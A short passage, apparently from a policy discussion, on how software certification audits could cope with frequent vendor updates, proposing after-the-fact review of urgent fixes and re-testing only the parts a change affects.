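**Frequent updates** are the hardest problem. Requiring a new audit for every release would delay security fixes and might lead vendors to combine them into fewer releases, but if no release needed one, the certificate would soon be out of date. A workable rule would let vendors install urgent fixes at once and have an auditor review them afterwards. For other releases, the auditor could repeat only the tests that the change affects, as in the hospital's own audit. This would be cheaper for vendors that kept the gate separate, because most updates would not change it.
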